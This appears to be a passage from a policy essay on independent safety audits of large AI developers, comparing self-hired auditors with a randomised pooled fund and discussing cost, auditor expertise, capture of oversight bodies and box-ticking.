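A hypothetical developer spends $40 billion on AI infrastructure. In its safety framework, it promises to test every new model's cyberattack skills before staff use the model widely. This year, it ran one of these tests two weeks late. Three qualified, honest auditors are available. Given the same evidence, the strictest has a 90 percent chance of reporting the delay as a serious failure, the second a 60 percent chance and the most lenient a 30 percent chance.

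In the first scheme, the developer hires its own auditor, as it could in Illinois. The developer invites proposals, asks each candidate how it treats late tests and picks the most lenient. The report has a 30 percent chance of describing a serious failure, although nobody has lied or offered a bribe. The developer receives the report, redacts it and publishes it. If the auditor was easy to work with, it will probably be hired again.

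In the second scheme, the developer pays $20 million, or 0.05 percent of its spending, into a pooled fund that picks an auditor at random. The chance of a serious finding rises to 60 percent, the average for the three auditors. The fund could also have one of the other two auditors, picked at random, repeat one audit in five. If the auditors judge the evidence independently, the chance that at least one reports a serious failure is 87 percent when an audit is repeated and about 65 percent overall. The repeats add only about five percentage points because these auditors are honest. They would matter more if an auditor were tempted to soften its findings.

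The developer still has influence in the second scheme. It wrote the promise and could replace it next year with a looser one. It also keeps the test records, and if it withholds those that show the date of the test, even the strictest auditor will probably miss the delay. A private test like the one in the double-blind Gemini pilot would not help, because it examines the model rather than the company's records. The developer may also request redactions, hire the auditor's staff later and send a representative to the fund's board.

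Choosing the auditor at random removes the advantage of shopping for one, but auditors need other powers to find missing records. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing internal documents with public ones, sampling logs at random and offering rewards to whistleblowers. They would also have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. None of these measures requires a fund, because a developer that hired its own auditor could accept them too.

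### Cost, expertise, capture and box-ticking

Cost is probably the weakest objection to audits for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2 percent of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues stress that their estimates are very uncertain, and the figures may leave out much of the time the developer's staff would spend answering questions. Audits would be a greater burden on start-ups, some of which might not launch a product as a result. The Illinois revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

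People are scarcer than money. A contribution of $10 million could pay for about ten AAL-2 audits, so a fund with five members could afford at least 50 a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people at specialised nonprofits and government institutes work full-time on safety testing of the most advanced AI. They think the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels by drawing on academics and large professional firms, but could not immediately meet universal demand for the highest.

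The industry group NetChoice (2026) objected in testimony against the Illinois bill that no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for such audits. It has an interest in avoiding the requirement, but its description of the field is fair. It also warned of penalties of up to $3 million, though that maximum applies only to repeat violations, and the Illinois General Assembly capped the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. The law gives developers about 18 months to prepare. Accounting firms could enter the market quickly because the law also lets audit firms bring in technical specialists as contractors. These firms know how to check whether a company followed its procedures, but they may not notice if those procedures are pointless.

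Every scheme also creates a new body that developers could try to capture, such as a fund, a regulator or a certification board. Influencing that body would be harder than choosing an auditor, because rivals and outsiders would be watching. But a developer would also gain more by succeeding, since a captured fund could weaken every audit at once. Competitors might also use a fund against each other, for instance by backing methods that make a rival's models look bad. Publishing the selection rules, the conflicts of interest and the reasons for each change of method would make both kinds of abuse easier to spot.

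Box-ticking is the hardest problem, because the usual remedies for bias can make it worse. Precise criteria let a second auditor prove the first wrong, as legal pollution limits did in Gujarat. But developers can learn to satisfy precise criteria without becoming safer, and the criteria may be out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues would therefore fix the goals but let auditors choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. An auditor with that freedom is more likely to notice a new danger, but is also harder to check and easier to accuse of unfairness.
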